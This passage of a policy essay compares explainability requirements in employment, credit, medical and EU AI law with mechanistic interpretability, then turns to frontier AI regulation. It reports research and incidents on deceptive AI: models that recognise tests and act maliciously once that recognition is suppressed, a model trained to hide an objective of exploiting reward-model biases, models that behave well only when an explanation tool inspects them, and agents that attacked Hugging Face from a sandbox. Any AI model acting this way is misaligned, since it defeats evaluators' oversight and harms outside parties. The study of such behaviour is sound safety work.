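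In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the EEOC did so. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines conflict with Title VII and the Constitution because they push employers into race-conscious decisions to avoid liability (summarized in National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional*, 2026). The department would presume that aptitude tests and similar screening methods are job-related. It would also make the applicant prove that a specific practice caused the disparity, which is harder when the practice is an opaque model.

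In October, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to rescind the interpretive parts of its Uniform Guidelines, which probably include the advice on identifying adverse impact. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* reports that the agency planned to finish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. Later in October, the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to withdraw guidance on screening out applicants with criminal records, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026).

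None of this repeals Title VII, so applicants can still sue. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts, as Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* points out, though employers will cite it. Agencies can still use the same statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026). Rejected applicants may sue an employer over a poor ratio if it leaves the tool alone, but if it adjusts the tool specifically to raise one group's ratio, people in another group may accuse it of intentional discrimination.

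### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known outcome audit comes from health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm used to select patients for a programme of extra medical support. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent.

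Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions at that threshold compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers estimated that if the algorithm had treated equally sick patients alike, Black patients' share of those above the threshold would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. When the researchers worked with the developer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same score fell by 84 per cent.

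The researchers found the problem without tracing the model's computations. They did need to know what the developers had trained it to predict, which a bank validator would also ask when evaluating conceptual soundness, and they needed a measure of health independent of the algorithm. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs, as in a bank's outcomes analysis, would have passed the algorithm.

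### What an audit can miss

A Local Law 144 audit measures even less. It doesn't check whether the people selected are good at the job, so software that picks applicants at random would do very well. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50 could have perfect impact ratios.

Rare failures are also hard to find. Suppose a video-interview tool fails completely for applicants with a speech disorder that affects one in 10,000 applicants. An audit of 2,000 applicants has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and one rejection would make no visible difference to the ratios. Someone who knew how the tool processed speech might think to test for this.

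Nor does a ratio reveal why two groups fared differently. The hiring example with a ratio of 0.60 could look like this:

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 75 of 100 | 15 of 20 |
| Inexperienced | 25 of 100 | 45 of 180 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 |

Within each row, the software selects men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because fewer of the women have experience. If the job doesn't require experience, the employer should probably stop counting it. The remedy would be different if the software marked women down directly. An auditor could test for direct discrimination by changing only the names on applications. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* used this method on several language models of the time and found moderate differences by race and gender. Local Law 144 doesn't require such a test.

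Even with complete data, an auditor has to choose between measures of fairness. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 32 of 100 women who apply would do the job well. Software that selected exactly these 82 people would have an impact ratio of 0.64 and fall below the benchmark. Selecting 41 people from each group would raise the ratio to 1.00, but the employer would have to reject at least nine capable men and hire at least nine women who would not do the job well.

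Real software makes mistakes, which leads to another conflict. Suppose 50 male and 32 female applicants would do well in a job. The software selects 50 men, of whom 40 would do well, and 20 women, of whom 16 would. Its recommendations are equally reliable for both sexes, since 80 per cent of each group selected would do well. But it has rejected 20 per cent of the capable men and 50 per cent of the capable women. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that when the groups' true success rates differ, an imperfect model whose recommendations are equally reliable for both groups must have at least one error rate that differs between them.

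The employer, a civil-rights agency and the capable woman whom the software rejected could each reasonably prefer a different measure. New York City requires only selection or scoring rates, so the published audit would show the ratio of 0.40 but not that the software rejected half of the capable women.

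## Legal understanding compared with mechanistic interpretability

An impact ratio shows how often hiring software selects women compared with men, but not what the software computes. A bank validator, a rejected borrower and an interpretability researcher would each want to know something different. Their questions fall into five groups, which the boosted-tree credit model from the earlier examples can illustrate:

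| What someone can understand | In the credit example |
|---|---|
| Why the developers designed the model as they did | They thought trees would capture patterns that a logistic formula misses |
| Where the model fails | It catches fewer future defaulters in a recession |
| How outputs vary with inputs | Estimated risk rises between incomes of $50,000 and $60,000 |
| Why one decision came out as it did | The bank refused an applicant on $60,000 whom it would have accepted on $50,000 |
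| What computation occurs inside | The applicant's data followed particular branches in several hundred trees, whose outputs added up to 9 per cent |

People can have one kind of understanding without the others. Researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model learned how often it failed, although Epic kept the details secret. JPMorgan's staff could read every formula in their value-at-risk spreadsheet and still didn't know that one was wrong.

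### What each regime asks for

| Regime | What someone must understand | Who | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision | Design, weaknesses, and how outputs vary with inputs | Validators and managers | Critical review by competent, objective people, in proportion to the risk |
| US credit law | Why one decision came out as it did | The lender, then the applicant | Specific and accurate principal reasons |
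| GDPR | Why one decision came out as it did, and the procedure behind it | The person affected | A concise, intelligible account that helps them contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Design, weaknesses and the meaning of an output | Authorities and deployers | Transparency "sufficient" for appropriate use |
| US medical device law | Where the model fails | The FDA, then clinicians | Evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use |
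| EU and UK trading rules | How the algorithm generally operates and where it could do harm | Compliance, risk and trading staff | A general understanding for compliance staff, and more for those who run the algorithms |
| New York City's hiring law | How selection rates differ between groups | The auditor, then the public | The required ratios, with no pass mark |
| New York's insurance guidance | Where outcomes differ between groups, and whether a lawful reason explains it | The insurer | A documented reason and a search for fairer alternatives |

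None of these regimes clearly requires anyone to understand a model's internal computation. The United Arab Emirates comes closest, with a rule against third-party models that a firm does not fully understand. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority also refers to a model's workings when it defines explainability, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the definition concerns how far people can understand them "in non-technical terms". International standards for capital models make a bank's directors responsible for understanding the consequences and limitations of a model's output, which they can do without following its calculations.

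*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) takes a similar view of the AI Act. It sorts the Act's duties partly by who receives an explanation and what it must explain, then ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match those duties. Under this approach, the law requires an explanation with certain properties, and a company may use any method that provides them.

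### Rules that people can't follow and rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that people calling for explanation tend to confuse. One is that a model can be inscrutable, which they define as having rules so complex, numerous and interdependent that people can't follow them. This is close to what "opaque" has meant so far. In their view, understanding a model requires being able to simulate it, by working out its output from the inputs or at least predicting how the output would change if the inputs did. This is easier if the model has few variables, each variable has a steady effect in one direction, and small changes in the inputs don't cause sudden jumps in the output.

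A model is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but can't find a sensible explanation for them. For example, a credit scorecard from around 1980 gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 to those who had stayed between six and 17 months, and 27 to those who had stayed between 18 months and almost three and a half years. Applicants didn't get back to 39 until they had stayed seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use this scorecard to illustrate complexity, but the residence rule on its own is easy to follow. It is hard to explain, though, why a newcomer should be a better risk than someone who has stayed for two years.

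US credit law addresses only inscrutability, and only in part. A lender using that scorecard could give "length of residence" as the reason in a refusal letter without defending the rule. Selbst and Barocas contrast such letters, which list the facts that mattered to one outcome, with the GDPR, which they read as requiring an explanation of the decision's logic. The CJEU has since narrowed that difference by approving counterfactual explanations. Neither law requires the company to show that its rule is reasonable.

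Bank supervisors address the second problem when they ask why a variable should predict default, as does New York's insurance regulator when it asks for a legitimate reason behind a disparity. The AI Act addresses it to a lesser extent by requiring providers to document the rationale for their design choices. Device trials, trading limits and New York City's hiring audits address neither problem, so an inscrutable model that follows a strange rule can satisfy all three.

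It is hard to say how intuitive a rule should have to be. Intuition helped doctors reject the asthma rule, but machine learning is most valuable when it finds patterns people would not have expected. Selbst and Barocas argue that insisting on causes instead of correlations helps little, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. They would instead have developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected, much as the 2011 bank guidance did.

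Mechanistic interpretability tries to make neural networks less inscrutable. Even a complete account of a network's computations would not settle whether a lender should refuse people loans for the reasons found in those computations.

### Features and attribution graphs

Engineers can read every number in a language model, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. One likely cause is that the network represents more concepts than it has units. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the first network's activity using a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as Texas.

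Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Language models contain attention layers, which move information between words, and other layers that process the information at each word. The researchers kept the attention layers and trained features to imitate the others:

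aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the model's internal state when it reaches layer l. The matrix Eₗ turns this state into feature activations, aₗ, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. The D matrices turn the feature activations from that layer and all earlier ones into ŷₗ, an approximation of the layer's real output. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

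For a single prompt, the researchers can then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words. The weight of a line between two features is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the strength of their connection. Where the features fail to reproduce the original model, the graph has an error node that influences later features but that nobody can interpret.

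In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This kind of intervention is much better evidence of how the model works than a graph, which is only suggestive.

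The two papers also report how much the method misses:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the feature-based copy of the small model predicted the same next word as the original | 50%, on prompts that the original got right without being very confident |
| Error in reproducing the layers' outputs | 11.5% for the small model, 21.7% for Haiku |
| Influence on the output that one example graph traced back to the prompt | 61% |
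| Correlation between one feature's predicted influence on another and the effect of switching it off | 0.72 |
| Prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight into Haiku | About a quarter |

Lindsey and colleagues say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, even for the successful prompts. The predictions were also less accurate for effects many layers after an intervention.

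Some of the method's failures matter a great deal for legal uses. When the researchers asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose option B because features marked B as correct. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention, which the method does not explain. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software that was disguised with jumbled capital letters and spelling. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal to those words.

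Outsiders can now try the method on models with public weights, using software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts these graphs, reports that researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organizations have worked with Anthropic's researchers to replicate and extend the results.

### Words that a model has not yet written

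A newer method looks for words that a model is likely to produce later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, applies it to more recent Claude models. For each layer l, the researchers calculated

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where h(l, t) is the model's internal state at layer l and word position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in that state would affect the final layer. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts, so that it reflected the model's general tendencies rather than one context. Multiplying a state by Jₗ and then applying the model's own output step gives a ranked list of words.

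For example, when the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked highly just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

They also split the model's representation of each concept into a part that these word directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. A small, fairly readable part of the model's activity therefore had most of the influence on what it reported.

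This part accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's overall activity. When the researchers suppressed this part, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences. The lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and the basic method misses concepts that are not single units in the model's vocabulary. An auditor who reads the lists could therefore miss a great deal.

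### Interpretability in safety assessments

Anthropic included tests based on mechanistic interpretability in the safety assessment it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. None of the regimes in the table above required such tests.

The July 2026 study shows why a developer might want such tests. During evaluations of whether models behave as intended, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the internal lists. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model had registered the test as artificial. When they removed those representations, the models sometimes behaved maliciously in ways the ordinary test had not revealed.

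This is a serious problem for any regime that relies on performance evidence. The IDx-DR trial could predict how the device would perform in clinics because the device could not distinguish a trial from an ordinary appointment. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a larger test of the same kind will make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

### Could an attribution graph explain a credit refusal?

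Suppose a language model reads a loan application and outputs "refuse". A graph traces 25 per cent of the influence on that word to an unpaid bill, 20 per cent to a short job history and 16 per cent to the rest of the application (an invented split). The total is 61 per cent, as in the example graph above, and the other 39 per cent comes from error nodes. If 30 of those 39 points came from the applicant's postcode, the postcode would be the main reason for the refusal, but the graph would not show this.

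The lender could get a better answer by running the model many times on the application with and without the unpaid bill, then testing the job history and the postcode the same way. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how the bill led to the refusal, so the extra detail in a graph has little legal value.

A graph could be more useful for checking reasons that the model itself writes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to do a calculation that involved multiplying a cosine by five, and suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that Haiku got this number by dividing the suggested answer by five, with no sign of a real calculation. If a lender copies a language model's stated reasons into its letters, those reasons may likewise read well but have little to do with the decision.

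*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance for multi-step AI agents will depend more on reconstructing their inputs, tool use, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's written reasoning. A lender could keep those records with ordinary software. The paper describes a full mechanistic understanding of such agents as "far beyond current capabilities".

### Could a bank's validation file reveal a hidden objective?

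Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model to which Marks and colleagues had given a hidden objective. Its training data described a fictional study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and penalized it for mentioning the biases. The model also began to exploit biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting. When asked for a poem, it added a verse about the poem itself roughly 85 per cent of the time.

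A thorough bank validator would have had a reasonable chance of finding something wrong. Someone who read the training data might have found the fictional study, and ordinary testing would have shown the model adding chocolate to soup recipes. But the validator could easily have recorded these as separate faults and asked the developers to correct each one. Asking the model for its reasons would not have helped, because it had learned not to reveal them.

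The features showed that the faults were connected. One feature representing the biases was active in all 100 test prompts when they were formatted as a conversation, but in only one of them without that format. When the researchers suppressed a group of related features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. In another test, the model ended a list of law schools by telling the user to call emergency services in 42 per cent of responses and to vote in 56 per cent. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6 and 0 per cent. For the chocolate habit, though, most of the influence came from elsewhere in the network.

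These researchers had a large advantage over an ordinary auditor because they knew the model's hidden objective. They had also trained their features on data that included the fictional study.

A rare hidden objective would be much harder for the validator to find. If 10,000 varied tests reveal no failure, the validator can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times daily. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

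Interpretability can't yet rule out a hidden objective either. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the problem of credibly showing that a model has no dangerous mechanisms "currently largely unsolved", even when the model's weights are public. The validator can test any suspicious feature that a search finds, but a search may find nothing because it missed the part of the network that matters.

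### Whether the legal standards are good enough

Lawmakers can defend the existing standards as deliberately practical. A borrower needs to know whether to dispute an unpaid bill, and a doctor needs to know how often a device is wrong. Requiring companies to explain the internal computation would add cost without helping either of them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) observes that regulators set requirements for outcomes and leave the method open, so a company could use mechanistic evidence when it helps. The paper also treats a 2023 CFPB demand for specific reasons as the most technically precise of these requirements, although the CFPB withdrew its guidance on that point in 2025.

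The opposing argument is that lawmakers designed these standards for models with a few named inputs and a fixed task. Selbst and Barocas largely set aside the problem of features with no obvious meaning, because experts normally chose the inputs to credit models by hand. They also noted that American credit models seemed fairly simple, probably because of the duty to give reasons. Neither point holds for a language model, which learns its own features and can do thousands of tasks.

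*The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that post-hoc explanations have very little value for legislators who want transparency. It recommends considering interpretable models and openly accepting any loss of accuracy. A bank can follow this advice by going back to an additive credit model, but nobody has an interpretable model that can do what a large language model does.

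Interpretability researchers have not yet said precisely how their work would help companies comply with the law. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that interpretability could help AI developers carry out the model evaluations that the AI Act requires, and help people enforce their GDPR right to an explanation. But it also says that current efforts to govern frontier AI rarely specify how anyone would use mechanistic understanding. The GDPR suggestion seems weaker, since the CJEU has ruled that a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation, and an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would be no easier for a rejected applicant to read.

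The practical defence is convincing for credit scores, eye screening and other fixed tasks, where people can define a correct result and test for it under realistic conditions. It is much weaker for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance and its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour in untested uses. Mechanistic evidence would be most useful for these models, even if it covered only part of the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes it as feasible in the near term to study a few mechanisms that matter for safety, such as those involved in following harmful instructions or suppressing human oversight.

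## What the precedents show about frontier AI

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier AI to describe their models, test them and explain how they manage the risks. None of these laws makes a model's release depend on anyone understanding its internal computations.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to document each model for the authorities and to tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. The documentation must cover the main design choices, what the model optimizes for and, where applicable, the relevance of its parameters. Providers of credit-scoring systems must document much the same things. The developer of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can comply without explaining what any of them does.

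Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Developers that sign its safety chapter decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, release a model only if they judge that it meets that standard, and justify the decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office. They are also expected to guard against models that hide their abilities during tests, but they can choose how.

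California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. The state can seek fines for violations, but developers don't need its permission to release a model. Many companies already had such frameworks; METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve, the first from September 2023. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban.

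OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California and EU rules in one document. It also applies to some models that OpenAI uses only internally, since a model could evade human oversight during internal use too.

These laws resemble bank supervision more than credit law. A developer has to defend its decision to release a model, as a bank has to defend its choice of model, but it doesn't have to explain individual outputs to the people they affect. The developer's own employees are also the first to judge whether the defence is good enough.

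### Requiring understanding before release

The precedents can support a strict rule that nobody may deploy a frontier model without understanding it. The CFPB took roughly this position on credit models in 2022, when it told lenders not to use a model if they couldn't give accurate reasons for its decisions. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective is a stronger argument for the rule, because its predictions were accurate and only someone who read them could see the danger.

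In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adds an argument specific to AI. He writes that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it deceives people, much as asking someone whether they are a terrorist is a poor way to find out. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work.

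He also cites mortgage lending, where he believes the legal duty to explain decisions blocks the use of models people can't see inside. This overstates US credit law, which requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender may be able to find those reasons by testing the model from outside.

Amodei opposed mandatory interpretability tests "at least at this stage", because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He wanted developers to disclose how they used interpretability before release. He also bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, though Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems by 2027. If he is right, a strict rule adopted in 2025 could have kept new frontier models off the market until the 2030s.

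Barrett and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking decision-makers to understand the whole system and the safety argument, as well as the model. This requirement is more practical, but it still needs a standard for how much understanding is enough.

OpenAI has proposed something close to a condition of understanding. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold of capability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, eight days earlier. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

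perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

where N is the number of words in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. The figure depends on the text and on how each model divides it into units, so developers would have to agree on both before comparing their models.

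To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that its model is monitorable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. This condition is testable, but it is weaker than interpretability because a model can write reasoning that doesn't match its computation, as Anthropic's cosine example showed.

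### Requiring it by degree

A more flexible rule would require more understanding of a model where its mistakes could do more harm, and accept other safeguards where that understanding falls short. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose this for banks, with waivers for complex models that perform much better. The law firm Debevoise reasons similarly in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025). Nobody needs to know why an image model chose a particular font for a document's cover, but an applicant refused a mortgage may well need an explanation.

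OpenAI's safety cases fit this approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case for an office agent might claim that it cannot send customer data outside the company, then support the claim with network settings, attempted break-ins and monitoring records. Evidence from inside the model could support one step of the argument without having to support every step.

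OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in training guidelines published on 29 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but not deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release.

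OpenAI has also imposed constraints that bank supervisors would recognize. Its *Preparedness Framework* prohibits deploying a model with "High" capability in certain dangerous areas until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. After determining that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

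But a safety case can be only as good as the people allowed to reject it. American bank supervisors wanted a model's critics to have enough influence to get it changed. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or overrule, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned successor to Astra, is evidence that this process can stop a release, but outsiders can't tell how often it should have stopped one and didn't.

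*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News details in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would assess risks before they start training a frontier model, use it internally, or release it. They would give independent evaluators access close to an employee's. Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit developers. The authorities could block a model that posed unacceptable risks or lacked safeguards appropriate to its capabilities.

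Amodei proposed a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Mynavi News explains that the delay gives human researchers time to study the new model, though they don't have to reach a set level of understanding before it ends. Upstart gave up its no-action letter because it feared a review would take too long. A fixed period avoids that kind of delay but can end before anyone has learned enough, so Amodei would let the authorities extend it.

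### Relying on tests, limits and audits

If a hospital can use an opaque eye-screening device and a trading firm can use an opaque algorithm, it is reasonable to ask why frontier AI should face stricter requirements. London argues that in medicine, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Companies also give employees access to bank accounts and customer records without understanding how their brains work, relying instead on reference checks, access restrictions and audits.

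A regulator can write a test or a limit without waiting for interpretability to mature, and companies can use any technology that meets it. Most current frontier AI law already takes this approach and also requires documentation.

The comparison with employees is weaker than it looks. Unlike an employee, a model cannot go to prison for stealing, and thousands of copies of it can make exactly the same mistake at the same moment, which employees rarely do. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other bank agencies ask banks to consider a similar problem, the aggregate risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods. The guidance does not cover frontier models, but the concern applies even more strongly to them because many companies rent the same few models.

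Limits can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from an environment meant to contain them. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors frontier models in most settings and trains them without live internet access. A trading limit is easier to enforce because the algorithm isn't searching for a way around it.

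OpenAI's preferences for government action are mixed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, written for the company, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed international technical standards that governments could choose to adopt. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI did not intend these standards as a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release testing or approval.

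### Where the comparison breaks down

Every regime that accepts performance evidence or limits on use depends on someone being able to say what the model is for. The eye-screening device IDx-DR has one narrow use, but a general-purpose model has no comparable boundary. An agent with ten tools, such as email, a web browser and a payment system, has 100,000 possible sequences of five tool calls, before counting differences in what it writes in each call. The company using the agent can restore some of the boundary by allowing only certain tasks, but it then loses some of the uses it paid for.

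Outcomes analysis depends on learning later whether an output was right. A bank finds out whether a borrower repaid, but a company that asks a frontier model how to reorganize its sales team may never know whether different advice would have worked better. Some frontier AI outputs can still be checked. A company can test the software a model writes and can find out whether an invoice went to the right supplier.

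Rare disasters are harder to test for. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one task in 100 million ends in disaster, a developer would need to run about 300 million realistic tests without a disaster. It also can't rely on learning from failures if it wants to prevent the first one.

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, so engineers in other industries calculate them. If two cooling pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand about once in a million. The calculation works because engineers know the failure rate of each part and understand how the parts could fail together. Nobody has such figures for the parts of a language model. Two AI monitors may also miss the same attack because they were trained on similar data. OpenAI acknowledges in its guidelines that "emergent complexity" makes it difficult for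 AI safety cases to be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. This difficulty is one of the better arguments for studying a model's internals.

The people harmed may also have no contract with the developer or its customer. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiments. Knight Capital, by contrast, lost its own money, which gave it and its competitors a strong reason to improve their controls. Harm to outsiders also occurs under older regimes, but on a smaller scale, as when Citigroup's mistaken order pushed down share prices across Europe. Liability can make developers pay for some of the harm, and Amodei wants to preserve it alongside regulation, but it would do much less good after a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

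Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. Slack and colleagues built models that behaved well only when an explanation tool was examining them. Volkswagen similarly built diesel cars that reduced their emissions during official tests. Researchers helped expose this by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

Frontier models have learned to recognize tests to some degree, though nobody programmed them to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined how well models could tell tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but in Anthropic's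 July 2026 experiments, suppressing internal signs of recognition sometimes led newer models to behave maliciously.

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognize tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. These thresholds need careful design because training a model to stop mentioning that it is in a test may lower the measured rate without making the model any worse at recognizing tests. OpenAI's guidelines address a related risk by hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders used to reward the model, so that it doesn't learn to write whatever earns a high score.

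Ordinary tests can also miss problems that emerge in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured and that appeared when staff used a model for long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited use. The 2011 bank guidance recommended roughly the same response to a deficient model. The response worked because the first users were inside the company and someone noticed the failures in time.

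### An office agent and the 2011 guidance

Suppose a wholesaler rents a general-purpose agent and gives it access to the company's email, accounts, customer records and payment system. Staff can ask it for anything, but mostly they ask it to pay suppliers. The wholesaler isn't a bank, and the 2026 guidance wouldn't cover the agent if it were. Its managers decide to apply the 2011 tests anyway:

| Test | Can the wholesaler run it? | Why |
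|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | For some tasks | "Pay invoices that match an order" is precise enough to test, but "help the staff" isn't |
| Review the theory and assumptions | No | No theory predicts how this training method will make the agent treat an unusual invoice |
| Check the development data | Hardly | The developer keeps most of the data to itself |
| Compare with alternatives | Yes | Clerks and ordinary invoice software can process the same invoices |
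| Sensitivity analysis | Partly | Staff can change an amount or a name and rerun the task, but can't try every wording of an email |
| Stress testing | Partly | Staff can send forged emails in a copy of the system, but the agent may recognize the copy |
| Process verification | Yes | Permissions, logs and payment software are open to ordinary checks |
| Outcomes analysis | For some tasks | The company learns whether it paid the right supplier, but not whether a business plan was the best one available |

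The managers first test the agent on 2,000 old invoices. It handles 1,990 correctly, compared with 1,980 for the clerks, so on performance alone the agent is better. (These figures are invented.) The managers then send it 200 forged emails in which a supplier appears to announce a new bank account. The agent changes the account in six cases, or 3 per cent.

Three per cent may be no worse than the clerks would do. But a criminal who finds wording that works can send it to every company that uses the same agent. The wholesaler can't find out what those six emails have in common inside the model, because it has no access to the weights. The developer has that access and might be able to find out.

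Under the 2011 guidance, the wholesaler would have to fix this deficiency, constrain the agent tightly or reject it. It can't fix the deficiency by retraining the model, because it only rents it. If it rejected the agent, it would have to go back to using clerks or buy conventional invoice software, which is a good option if the company only needs to pay invoices.

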